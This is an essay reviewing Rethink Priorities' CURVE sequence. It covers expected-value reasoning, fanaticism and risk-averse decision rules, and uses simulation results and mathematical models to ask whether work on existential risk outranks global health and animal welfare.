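# Rethink Priorities' CURVE sequence: does expected-value reasoning favor work on existential risk?

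## What the CURVE sequence asked and how it went about it

The CURVE sequence, short for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation", is a series of ten posts about how to choose among charitable causes. The Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works with foundations and charities, wrote it for the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out how to help others the most. The team published the posts on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, between 11 October and 7 November 2023, according to the dates on the forum's *Risk aversion* page.

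The sequence deals with three causes that compete for the movement's money: global health and development, animal welfare, and existential risk (x-risk), which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the opening post, Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck describe two common views about how to choose among them. The first is a rule: "We ought to set priorities based on what would maximize expected value." The second is that this rule puts reducing x-risk above everything else. Fischer and Clatterbuck doubt both, for separate reasons. Someone can accept the rule but deny that it favors x-risk work, or reject the rule and still favor x-risk work, for instance out of a special dread of the worst outcomes.

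### Expected value and very large numbers

Expected value is a weighted average. Take an action's possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Expected value maximization (EVM) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Rethink Priorities researcher Laura Duffy opens *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* with a choice between two rescues. Option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, so its expected value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 lives. Under EVM, B is the better choice, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

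Duffy then changes the example to 1.2 trillion lives and a probability of one in a hundred billion. The expected value is again 12 lives, so EVM still ranks the gamble above the near-certain rescue of ten people. This ranking holds however small the probability gets, as long as the number of lives grows in proportion.

The case for x-risk work rests on the same trade. Fischer and Clatterbuck compare a future in which humanity lasts another million years with one in which it lasts a few centuries. With a steady population, the longer future contains thousands of times as many people. According to Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bednets), people commonly assume that a project can reduce extinction risk by about one in ten thousand. A project with that chance of securing the longer future is worth, in expectation,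 one ten-thousandth of a million years, or a century of life for the whole population of the world. That is far more than any bednet program can achieve. This calculation assumes that a world which escapes this one danger will last a million years, and much of the sequence's second part is about that assumption.

Expected-value reasoning favors shrimps and insects when it is applied to animals instead of future people. In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck cites estimates that agriculture kills about 300 million cows a year, 70 billion chickens, 300 to 620 billion shrimps and more than a trillion insects. In her example, one project raises the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimps from −0.01 units each to zero, and another, at similar cost, raises the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 units each to 50. The human project adds 40,000 units for certain. The shrimp project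 adds a million units if shrimps are sentient (able to suffer or feel pleasure) and nothing if they are not. At a 10% probability of sentience, its expected gain is 100,000 units, and it has the higher expected gain at any probability above 4%. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls the result the "rebugnant conclusion".

This may seem absurd, but it results mostly from the number of animals, not just from tiny probabilities. Clatterbuck places the chance that small invertebrates are sentient nearer to one in ten than to one in a billion. In Pascal's mugging, by contrast, the probability is almost zero. A stranger claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. If you give the story any chance at all, a large enough promised reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Fischer and Clatterbuck add a stranger case, in which there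 is some chance that even microparticles are sentient. There are so many of them that maximizing expected value might mean spending every dollar on their welfare.

This pattern, in which tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh near-certain, ordinary benefits, is called fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats it as a problem for expected value theory in general. Fischer and Clatterbuck suggest that spending everything on shrimp or on x-risk may already be fanatical, but they note that someone who thinks so can still want to spend a great deal on both. Not everyone considers fanaticism a fault, and Fischer and Clatterbuck point readers to a 2021 defense of it by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson.

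A commenter under Rethink Priorities' opening post pointed out that EVM doesn't have to lead to fanaticism. A larger value can make up for any drop in probability only if value has no upper limit. One could instead maximize the expected value of a bounded function of total welfare, such as its arctangent, which rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1.58. Applied to lives saved in Duffy's example, this function gives Option A a score of about 1.46 and the trillion-life gamble a score of less than a ten-billionth. It still ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as a plain count of lives does.

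Clatterbuck replied that the team had focused on a different remedy, rounding very small probabilities down to zero. She wrote that people probably do this in practice, and that it avoids an apparent conflict between bounded utility and theories of what has value. The commenter denied that there was a conflict, because the utility curve represents only an attitude to risk.

I think the commenter has the better of this exchange.

 

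Another commenter invoked the best-known argument for EVM, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem proves that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The version of EVM that leads to Pascal's mugging also assumes that this function increases in proportion to the number of lives saved, which the theorem does not prove.

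### The ten posts

After the introduction, three posts explore alternatives to EVM. In Rethink Priorities' report on contractualism, Fischer and an anonymous collaborator use philosophical argument to work out what follows if morality is about what we can justify to each person our actions affect. Clatterbuck's report compares helping people, chickens and shrimp under several attitudes to risk, using simple made-up numbers. Duffy's report makes the same kind of comparison across all three causes, using simulations with cost-effectiveness estimates as inputs.

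Variants of Duffy's rescue show which attitudes these two reports have in mind:

- A person may refuse option B because it will almost certainly save nobody. This is difference-making risk aversion.
- Cut B's payoff to 900 lives and its expected value falls to 9, below A's. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may choose B all the same, so as not to leave 900 people to die.
- Add an option C, with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800. Its expected value is 36 − 18 = 18 lives, the highest of all, but nobody is sure of either probability. Ambiguity aversion counts against it.

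Four posts then assume EVM and examine whether it favors x-risk work. *How bad would human extinction be?* (Muñoz Morán 2023) extends a mathematical model by the philosopher Toby Ord to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk under different futures. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) examines the "time of perils", the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives this period. Bernard's report on uncertainty over time uses data from randomized trials in development economics to estimate how fast forecasts lose accuracy. Duffy's second report examines how x-risk work compares if only the next few generations count.

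The last two posts are practical. The first presents a cost-effectiveness model that lets users compare causes under their own assumptions. In the second, Rethink Priorities' co-CEOs explain how the organization will make decisions under uncertainty.

The trial data are the closest the sequence comes to direct observation, and they cover only 1 to 20 years. The results of the simulations and models follow from their inputs. Duffy says many of her inputs are guesses or considered judgments, and she asks readers to treat the results as conditional on them.

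### What the sequence leaves out

Fischer and Clatterbuck say at the start that they don't defend a particular split of resources for anyone, and the team doesn't argue at length that EVM is wrong. One commenter asked whether the alternatives might have equally odd consequences, since risk-averse rules sometimes pick a stochastically dominated option. An option is stochastically dominated if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Rethink Priorities replied that its main aim was to explore what the alternatives imply. The sequence therefore gives readers little reason to adopt an attitude to risk they have no sympathy for.

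The team also offers no theory of moral uncertainty, or how to act when one gives some credence to several moral theories. Jack Malde, who reviewed the whole series in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, prefers to score each action under every theory, weight the scores by one's credence in each theory, and pick the action with the highest total. Since Malde gives risk-neutral EVM the most credence, x-risk work needs only to be hugely valuable under EVM to outweigh everything else. But Baker observes that this rule inherits expected value theory's problem of fanaticism, so it isn't a neutral way to decide between EVM and its rivals.

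"Existential risk" in the sequence mostly means extinction, as the team conceded when a commenter objected to lumping all x-risks together. Malde thinks including other existential risks could change the answer. A world that survives one catastrophe may still be destroyed by the next, which limits the value of preventing any single catastrophe. Malde suggests that other turning points might set the course of events permanently, such as which values prevail when someone first builds artificial general intelligence, or the level of welfare of artificial minds once they start to multiply. He calls these thoughts very speculative and acknowledges that a better course may achieve little if extinction follows anyway.

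Another commenter asked about views on which no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering, or on which preventing such suffering comes before any other good. On these views, preventing terrible futures could take priority over preventing extinction. The team replied that these uncertainties were important and that the sequence did not address them. The contractualism report discusses risks of extreme future suffering, but only in terms of what contractualism implies about them.

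Another gap is that Duffy's simulations count only the direct effects of each intervention, not its side effects. One commenter struggled to justify any global health work because the usual analyses ignore its effects on animals, and the harm to them might exceed the benefit to people. A second commenter thought this was too strong, since people can roughly estimate such effects and act on the estimates, as they must for every cause. The team said it would like to think more about the problem.

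The most serious objection came from a commenter who thought the team had picked the wrong disagreement. Most of the people this commenter knew who had thought carefully and still put global health first were neither risk-averse nor opposed to consequentialism. They accepted maximizing expected value as a goal but distrusted explicit calculation as a way of reaching it. Someone might believe, for example, that players in war games win more often when they look for a plan that does well enough in many scenarios than when they look for the best one. That person could approach charity the same way without any view about what, in theory, one should maximize.

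Rethink Priorities agreed that it had no overall theory of how to handle such uncertainty. Because the team was only a few months old and the problems were hard, it had set out only to explore what alternatives to EVM imply for the choice of causes and to improve the tools for estimating the expected value of x-risk work. It hoped this groundwork would later help people build whole giving portfolios. Rethink Priorities thus answered the complaint about coverage but not the one about motives. If the commenter is right, few people who prefer global health resemble the risk-averse donors in the simulations, though the only evidence offered is one person's acquaintances. The commenter made an exception for the report on uncertainty over time, in which Bernard gives even a committed maximizer a reason to trust a long-range estimate less than a short-range one.

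## Simulations: how attitudes to risk change the ranking of causes

In her report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy asked how cautious a donor must be before existential risk work no longer looks like the best use of money. She simulated the cost-effectiveness of nine projects and scored them under expected value maximization and four more cautious rules. The ranking depends at least as much on what a donor is cautious about as on how cautious the donor is.

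### Four cautious rules

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, builds on another way of writing an expected value. Rank an action's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. You are certain to get at least x₁. You also have some chance of getting at least x₂, which would add x₂ − x₁, and so on up the list. REU puts each of these chances through a function r before multiplying:

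REU = x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(P₃)(x₃ − x₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xᵢ. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) is smaller than p, the better outcomes count for less and the worst ones for more.

Duffy describes degrees of caution by how likely a gamble must be to save 1,000 people before someone prefers it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral person needs a chance of 1%. For someone who needs 3%, r(0.03) must equal 0.01. Many curves meet that condition. With r(p) = p^1.313, for example, the 99% chance of saving 10 people in the rescue from Duffy's introduction scores 0.99^1.313 × 10, or about 9.9, and the 1% chance of saving 1,200 scores 0.01^1.313 × 1,200, or about 2.8. Under EVM the scores are 9.9 and 12, so this degree of caution reverses the ranking.

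That calculation counts only the lives the chooser saves, so it illustrates difference-making risk-weighted expected utility (DMREU), which Duffy and Clatterbuck created by applying Buchak's formula to the change an action brings about. Plain REU applies the formula to whole states of the world, and it can favor the long shot. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 1,200 people are in danger at all, and option B would certainly rescue them if they are. If the chooser picks B, the other ten people die, while picking A leaves a 1% chance of 1,200 deaths. With the same r, A now scores about −15.9 and B scores −10, so B wins by more than it does in expected value, where the figures are −12.1 and −10.

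Weighted linear utility (WLU), from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson, attaches the extra weight to values instead of ranks:

WLU = Σ pᵢ w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ pᵢ w(xᵢ)

WLU gives each outcome a weight, w(x), that increases with how bad the outcome is. Under DMREU, the weight depends only on the outcome's place in the ranking. Duffy applies WLU to the difference an action makes. She sets the value of the rest of the world to zero because she considers the true total intractable.

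Under DMREU and WLU, an x-risk project gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Duffy built the expected difference made (EDM) model for people who instead value lowering the probability of catastrophe. It multiplies the change in probability by the value at stake. Since nobody knows how large the change is, the model produces a wide range of estimates, and Duffy combines them with extra weight on the lowest. She also applies this weighting, called ambiguity aversion, to some of the REU results. She acknowledges that the right notion of credit may lie between these two views, since a project might avert a catastrophe only in combination with others.

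### The projects and their scores

The two global health projects are the Against Malaria Foundation and a group lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries, which has about a 24% chance of success. The animal projects are corporate campaigns to get hens out of cages, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical effort to reduce ammonia in the shrimp's water. Duffy puts the probability of sentience at about 90% for hens and 40% for shrimp. If they are sentient, she takes their average capacity for welfare to be 0.29 of a human's for hens and 0.44 for shrimp. The average is higher for shrimp because that estimate is so uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 2, and the upper end pulls up the average.

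The x-risk projects come in two types. A "risky" project has a lower chance of having any effect and less certainty that the effect is good, but a larger expected effect. A "conservative" project is more likely to work and less likely to backfire. Duffy models a "near-term" version of each type, with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years, and a "long-term" version, with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

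The table gives her results as corrected on 6 November 2023. Each score is a base-10 logarithm of cost-effectiveness per $1,000, so 3 means 1,000 units of good and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. Under EVM the unit is one disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted, where a DALY is a year of healthy life lost. Units can differ between columns, so comparisons work best within a column.

| Project | EVM | REU | REU, higher ambiguity aversion | EDM, lower ambiguity aversion | EDM, higher ambiguity aversion | DMREU | WLU |
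| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term risky x-risk | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | 3.7 | −5.1 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Long-term conservative x-risk | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Near-term risky x-risk | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 | 1.7 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Hen campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Near-term conservative x-risk | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
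| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Under expected-value maximization, the long-term risky project does about 80 times as much good per dollar as hen campaigns and 5,000 times as much as bednets. The near-term risky project only ties with hen campaigns. So even for an expected-value maximizer, the large lead of x-risk work depends on benefits that last tens of thousands of years.

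Avoid-the-worst aversion shrinks that lead in these simulations, even though losing the whole future is such a bad outcome. Under REU without ambiguity aversion, the long-term risky project is about 16 times as cost-effective as hen campaigns, down from 80. Duffy's REU model has eight possible states of the world, defined by the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. The bad states include mass suffering among hens, which is likely, so the rule gives extra value to relieving it.

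Difference-making aversion changes the ranking far more. All four x-risk projects score below zero under DMREU and WLU at the moderate levels of aversion in the table. Duffy finds that someone who demands a 3% chance in the choice about 1,000 lives would already reject every x-risk project under DMREU. Hen campaigns rank first, at about 40 times the cost-effectiveness of bednets, and turn negative only at the highest level of WLU aversion she tested. Their lead over bednets shrinks to less than tenfold if she cuts her estimate of hens' capacity to suffer to between 0.01 and 0.04 of a human's.

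Risk attitudes also affect how projects within a cause compare. The road safety project has the same expected value as bednets, but low to moderate difference-making aversion cuts its relative cost-effectiveness by at least half.

### Why the chance of backfiring matters so much

Under these rules, the risk that a project achieves nothing lowers its score toward zero, but only a chance of doing harm can make the score negative.

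Suppose a grant has a 2 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in a million chance of causing an equally bad one, so its expected value is positive. Under DMREU with r(p) = p^1.313, the weight on success falls about sixtyfold, from 2 in a million to 0.033 in a million, and the weight on disaster rises from 1 in a million to about 1.3 in a million. With the same chance of success, the grant would have to be about 80 times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one to break even.

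Raising the stakes doesn't improve a risky project's score under DMREU, because it multiplies the loss along with the gain. This is why the long-term risky project scores highest under EVM but lowest under DMREU, two orders of magnitude below its near-term version.

Conservative projects fail this test too, but they pass the one for ambiguity. EDM starts from estimates of how much a project changes the probability of catastrophe. A project that is unlikely to backfire has few negative estimates, so giving extra weight to the lowest ones barely lowers its value. The long-term conservative project drops only from 4.6 to 4.4 between the two levels of aversion. The risky project's worst estimates are very bad, so it falls from 3.7 to −5.1. A donor who dislikes ambiguity but counts a reduction in risk as an achievement can therefore justify funding conservative x-risk work.

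The negative scores are only as reliable as Duffy's guesses about how likely real x-risk grants are to backfire. She also models one small donation at a time, without diminishing returns or a portfolio of donations. A donor who worries about whether a whole movement makes a difference, and not just a single grant, can accept more long shots.

### Uncertain sentience and individual claims

Clatterbuck gets a similar reversal from simpler numbers, using Buchak's working example r(p) = p². In her comparison of shrimps with people, the shrimp project has the higher expected gain, 100,000 units to 40,000. Under REU, the shrimp project's improvement on doing nothing rises to 190,000 units, because the worst world is one in which shrimps are sentient and nobody helped them. The human project's improvement stays at 40,000. Under the difference-making version, the 10% chance of sentience is weighted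 as if it were 1%, so the shrimp project's score falls to 10,000 and the human project wins.

A third project helps a million chickens by two units each, with a 90% probability that chickens are sentient. It ranks above the other two under all of these rules. Its difference-making score should be 0.81 × 2,000,000, or 1.62 million. Clatterbuck's table lists half that, but the chicken project still ranks first by a wide margin.

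She notes that someone averse to futility might still help small animals by spreading money across five species, each with a 10% chance of sentience. If the chances are independent, the probability of helping at least one sentient species is 41%. They may not be independent, though, since invertebrates could all be sentient or all lack sentience.

Contractualism also counts against x-risk work, but for a different reason. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is suffering painful electric shocks, and you can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for ten minutes. Contractualists say you should free him, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and the viewers' complaints can't be added together. Rethink Priorities' contractualism report extends this to risk by measuring a person's claim by what that person can expect to gain.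 An x-risk project raises each living person's chance of survival only minutely, and any particular future person has almost no chance of existing, so their claims are much weaker than that of a very poor person at risk of malaria.

A commenter objected that contractualism also counts against bednets. If a net has a 0.3% chance of preventing a death, each recipient's claim is much weaker than that of someone who will certainly die without help. A strict contractualist would then have to save that one person rather than distribute 330 million nets, which would save nearly a million people. The report allows many claims to outweigh one if each is nearly as strong, but a 0.3% chance of rescue is far from certainty. The reply in the report's defense was that anyone with some credence in contractualism probably shouldn't give everything to x-risk work. That doesn't follow from the credence alone,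 because under Malde's way of combining moral theories, for instance, the stakes of a single theory can still determine the whole decision if they are the largest.

### Dominated choices and background uncertainty

Difference-making aversion can lead a person to choose a stochastically dominated option, as one commenter on the sequence had suspected. Greaves and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a coin toss. Suppose the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails if you do nothing. Option A adds 10 either way, so the total is 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails, so the total is 10 or 30. B is the better prospect for the world, because each option has a half chance of 10 and the other half chance is of 30 under B and 20 under A. Yet a difference-making agent who squares probabilities scores A at 10 and B at 7.5, and chooses A.

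Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a person isn't purely benevolent and may want a more meaningful life. Clatterbuck defended the attitude in 2024, in the team's follow-up series on Charitable Resource Allocation Frameworks and Tools (CRAFT). She points out that people also object to predictable waste by other donors, so the attitude isn't just vanity. Many also think that causing a good outcome has moral worth beyond making it more probable. The usual counterexample is someone who shoves a paramedic aside to be the one who saves the patient. Clatterbuck called this a very difficult objection and suggested that what matters may be that someone makes a difference, regardless of who.

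She also thought that choosing malaria nets over x-risk work probably isn't a dominated choice. An argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes this doubtful. Suppose you are so unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains that nearby totals seem about equally likely. Adding a gamble to that total raises the chance of exceeding any given level by roughly the gamble's expected value times the probability density at that level. The gamble with the higher expected value then gives a better chance of exceeding every level, so it stochastically dominates the other. The approximation fails for payoffs that are huge compared with the background uncertainty, so Tarsney can still allow people to ignore the most extreme long shots.

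Tarsney considers x-risk work a borderline case. He thinks background uncertainty is probably great enough that we are required to do this work when it maximizes expected value, but other reasonable estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion. Michael St Jules, a frequent commenter on the sequence, replied that too little of the background is independent of what we do. For example, how moral value depends on brain size affects both the value of our projects and the value of everything else.

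Clatterbuck saw that this could become a dilemma for every kind of risk aversion. If you count the background, it is so much larger than the effect of your action that you should behave much like an expected-value maximizer, but if you leave it out, you may pick dominated options. I don't think the CRAFT posts resolve this dilemma, and it weakens the case for basing decisions on the DMREU and WLU columns.

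### If the future might be terrible

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* that avoid-the-worst aversion can count against preventing extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that survival brings a 60% chance of a wonderful future worth +1, a 15% chance of a neutral one worth 0, and a 25% chance of a terrible one worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +0.35. With r(p) = p², the REU of survival is −1 + 0.75² + 0.6², or about −0.08, which is worse than extinction.

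None of the eight states in Duffy's model contains a terrible human future. The worst outcome for humanity is losing the future's value, so her positive REU scores for x-risk work depend on the assumption that survival is good. She lists extending the model to future suffering as work still to do.

A critic replied to Pettigrew that ordinary people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of dystopia. The critic argued that REU is a poor model of the caution people actually feel if it can recommend that. Pettigrew thinks that attitudes to risk are more like preferences than beliefs about facts, and that moral decisions should reflect the attitudes of those they affect. He grants that a utilitarian could consistently ignore other people's attitudes, and he isn't sure how to settle that disagreement.

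### Bounded value, rounding down and spreading bets

Every rule in this debate violates some principle that looks reasonable. Davis and Wildeford (2023), the organization's co-CEOs, list these violations in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) violates betweenness, the principle that a lottery between two options should never be better or worse than both of them. Weighted linear utility (WLU) violates homotheticity, the principle that mixing two options equally with the worst possible outcome should not change their order. Rounding small probabilities to zero violates continuity, because a tiny increase in an outcome's probability can make it decisive when it was irrelevant before.

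In a comment on their post, St Jules returned to bounded utility, which can curb fanaticism while keeping all of these principles. He added that EVM with unbounded value violates continuity too. Rethink Priorities replied that a bound doesn't help with another kind of gamble, in which an action has a 50.0001% chance of doing enormous good and otherwise does equal harm. St Jules agreed that rules that respect stochastic dominance can't easily avoid this problem. He pointed out that difference-making rules may only move it, so that a tiny change in probability reverses the verdict at, say, 70% instead of 50%.

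*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, part of Rethink Priorities' CRAFT series, returns to the idea of treating very small probabilities as zero. In the standard objection, a killer asteroid is approaching and a billion people can each fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Together they have about a 63% chance of success, but if everyone ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires. The post's defense applies best when the small number reflects ignorance instead of a known chance. Evidence about remote possibilities is often too coarse to separate one in a billion from zero, just as a ruler marked in centimeters is too coarse to separate 10.4 from 10.6. Even then, treating a possible catastrophe as impossible can be reckless, and the post allows for precaution when one kind of error would be much worse than the other.

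Davis and Wildeford don't endorse a single rule. They think uncertainty about which rule is right should affect decisions unless someone is unreasonably confident, perhaps above 90%, in one rule or in a set of rules that agree. They planned to keep calculating expected value, add REU and WLU, look for options that do well under all three, and spread resources where the rules disagree. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* similarly concludes that aversion to either risk or ambiguity can be a good reason for individual donors to divide their money among several charities. For example, a donor who splits a gift between two charities, each with an independent 50% chance of success, has a 75% chance of doing some good.

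## Mathematical models: when reducing extinction risk has very large expected value

A project that reduces extinction risk can have enormous expected value only if it protects an enormous future. Toby Ord wrote down a simple model of that future's value. Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, and the philosopher David Thorstad developed the same approach. The CURVE sequence builds on the work of all three.

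### Constant risk

In the simplest version, humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every period. Each period it survives is worth v, and nothing has value after extinction. The chance of surviving t periods is (1 − r)ᵗ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

When r is small, this is about v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

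Now suppose a project cuts the first period's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the first period by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting both that period and the future after it, so the project gains fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. When r is higher, the project removes more risk, but the future it protects is worth proportionally less. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century.

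In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad uses this result against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Several obvious changes to the model don't help them. If a project removes one percentage point of risk instead of a fixed fraction, it gains a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when the risk is 2%. If the project cuts the risk by 10% in every future century, the gain at 20% risk is still only five-ninths of a century. If each century is worth more than the last, cutting risk becomes more valuable, but the increase is largest when the risk is low. For example, if value grows as the cube of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains about 60 centuries when the risk is 20% per century and about 75 million when it is 0.2%.

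Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much assumptions about future extinction risk can change a published estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In one of their three models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which would probably end that future long before the million years were up, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk for only one century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

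### A time of perils

People who think the present is very dangerous can still defend a huge value for x-risk work if they expect the danger to pass. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe)

where V(safe) is the value of the future once the perils are over. The first term is never more than one century. The second can be very large, but only if the perils are short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad's examples use a 10% cut and a perilous risk of 20% per century. With two perilous centuries and a risk of 0.01% per century afterwards, the cut gains 160 centuries. With a later risk of 0.1%, it gains 16. If the perils last 20 centuries, the gain is 3 centuries even at the lower later risk, because humanity will probably die out before reaching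 safety.

A short time of perils also reverses the odd result about pessimism. The factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with r until r reaches 1/N, so with two perilous centuries, the same fractional cut in risk is worth about eight times as much at 20% risk as at 2%. Pessimism about the next century or two, combined with great optimism about everything after, makes x-risk work look astronomically valuable.

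Thorstad doubts that combination and finds three common arguments for it weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But several countries already contain 5% or more of the world's population, so uniting all countries would give decision-makers at most about twenty times as much reason to care about extinction. The argument needs risk to fall by far more than that. The second, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. His model assumes that they spend optimally and that consumption drives the risk, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. The third is that settling other planets will protect us. It would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad does not assess a fourth argument, that AI will end the perils,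 because it is too large a topic for the paper.

### Twenty scenarios

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the full version of the CURVE report on extinction, lets both risk and value change from year to year. The expected value of the future becomes

E = (1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

Each year's value is weighted by the chance of reaching that year. A project's value is E with the lowered risks minus E without them. The unit is a present-day year, meaning one year of the world as it was in 2023, with about 8 billion people at an average of 85% of full health.

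In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years and every year is worth the same. The yearly extinction risk is 0.2229% for the first century, which adds up to a 20% chance over the century, and 0.01% after that. The future is then worth about 5,116.5 present-day years. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises this by about 28.6, to about 5,145.2. This is an increase of about 0.56%, because the project makes surviving those five years about 0.56% more likely.

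No real project could come close to halving the world's extinction risk, so Muñoz Morán's main results assume a cut of one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The 20 scenarios combine four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, follow a time of perils, pass through two "great filters", or decay toward a low floor. A great filter (Robin Hanson's term) is an obstacle that a civilization must overcome to last, so a time of perils has one filter. Later filters might include the death of the sun or a meeting with hostile aliens.

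The value of a year can stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically, cubically, or along a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap. After 100 years, it has doubled under linear growth and increased eightfold under cubic growth. Cubic growth would fit a civilization that spreads through space at a steady speed in every direction, since the volume it occupies grows as the cube of time.

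The table gives the gain in present-day years when the cut lasts five years.

| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Decaying risk | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

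Even the smallest figure, 0.0005 present-day years, comes to about 3.4 million years of healthy life, at 0.85 healthy years per person. Buying that many through global health at $100 each would cost about $340 million, so a project that achieved the same cut in extinction risk for less would be more cost-effective than global health even in the least favorable scenario. However, the model doesn't include costs, and there is no published price for cutting the world's extinction risk by one ten-thousandth.

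The huge figures come from falling risk and fast growth together. Compared with the top-left corner, a time of perils alone multiplies the gain by about 18 and cubic growth alone by nearly 700, but the two together multiply it by about 110 million. Logistic growth is the exception because it can bring enormous value within a few centuries, perhaps through transformative AI, so the gain is 180 present-day years even without a fall in risk. A second great filter reduces the gain by only about a fifth.

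Thorstad warns that cubic growth is worth much less if expansion starts late, though how much less depends on the risk in the meantime. If risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving a 1,000-year delay, and most of the gain from cubic growth disappears. If risk is 0.01% per year, the chance is about 90%. The stronger objection is to the assumption of cubic growth, since demographers expect the population to shrink and cubic growth requires settlers to keep setting out in all directions for thousands of years.

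### How long the effect lasts

Persistence, or how long a project lowers the risk, can vary enormously. A law that limits computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for millennia. With constant risk and value, a one-year cut in risk gains 0.0001 present-day years. Fifty years of persistence gain 0.0047, close to fifty times as much, but 500 years gain only 0.030 and 2,000 years only 0.044, because later protection is useless if civilization has already died out. Under a time of perils, there is also little risk left to cut once the perils are over, so going from 50 to 500 years raises the gain only from 0.088 to 0.21.

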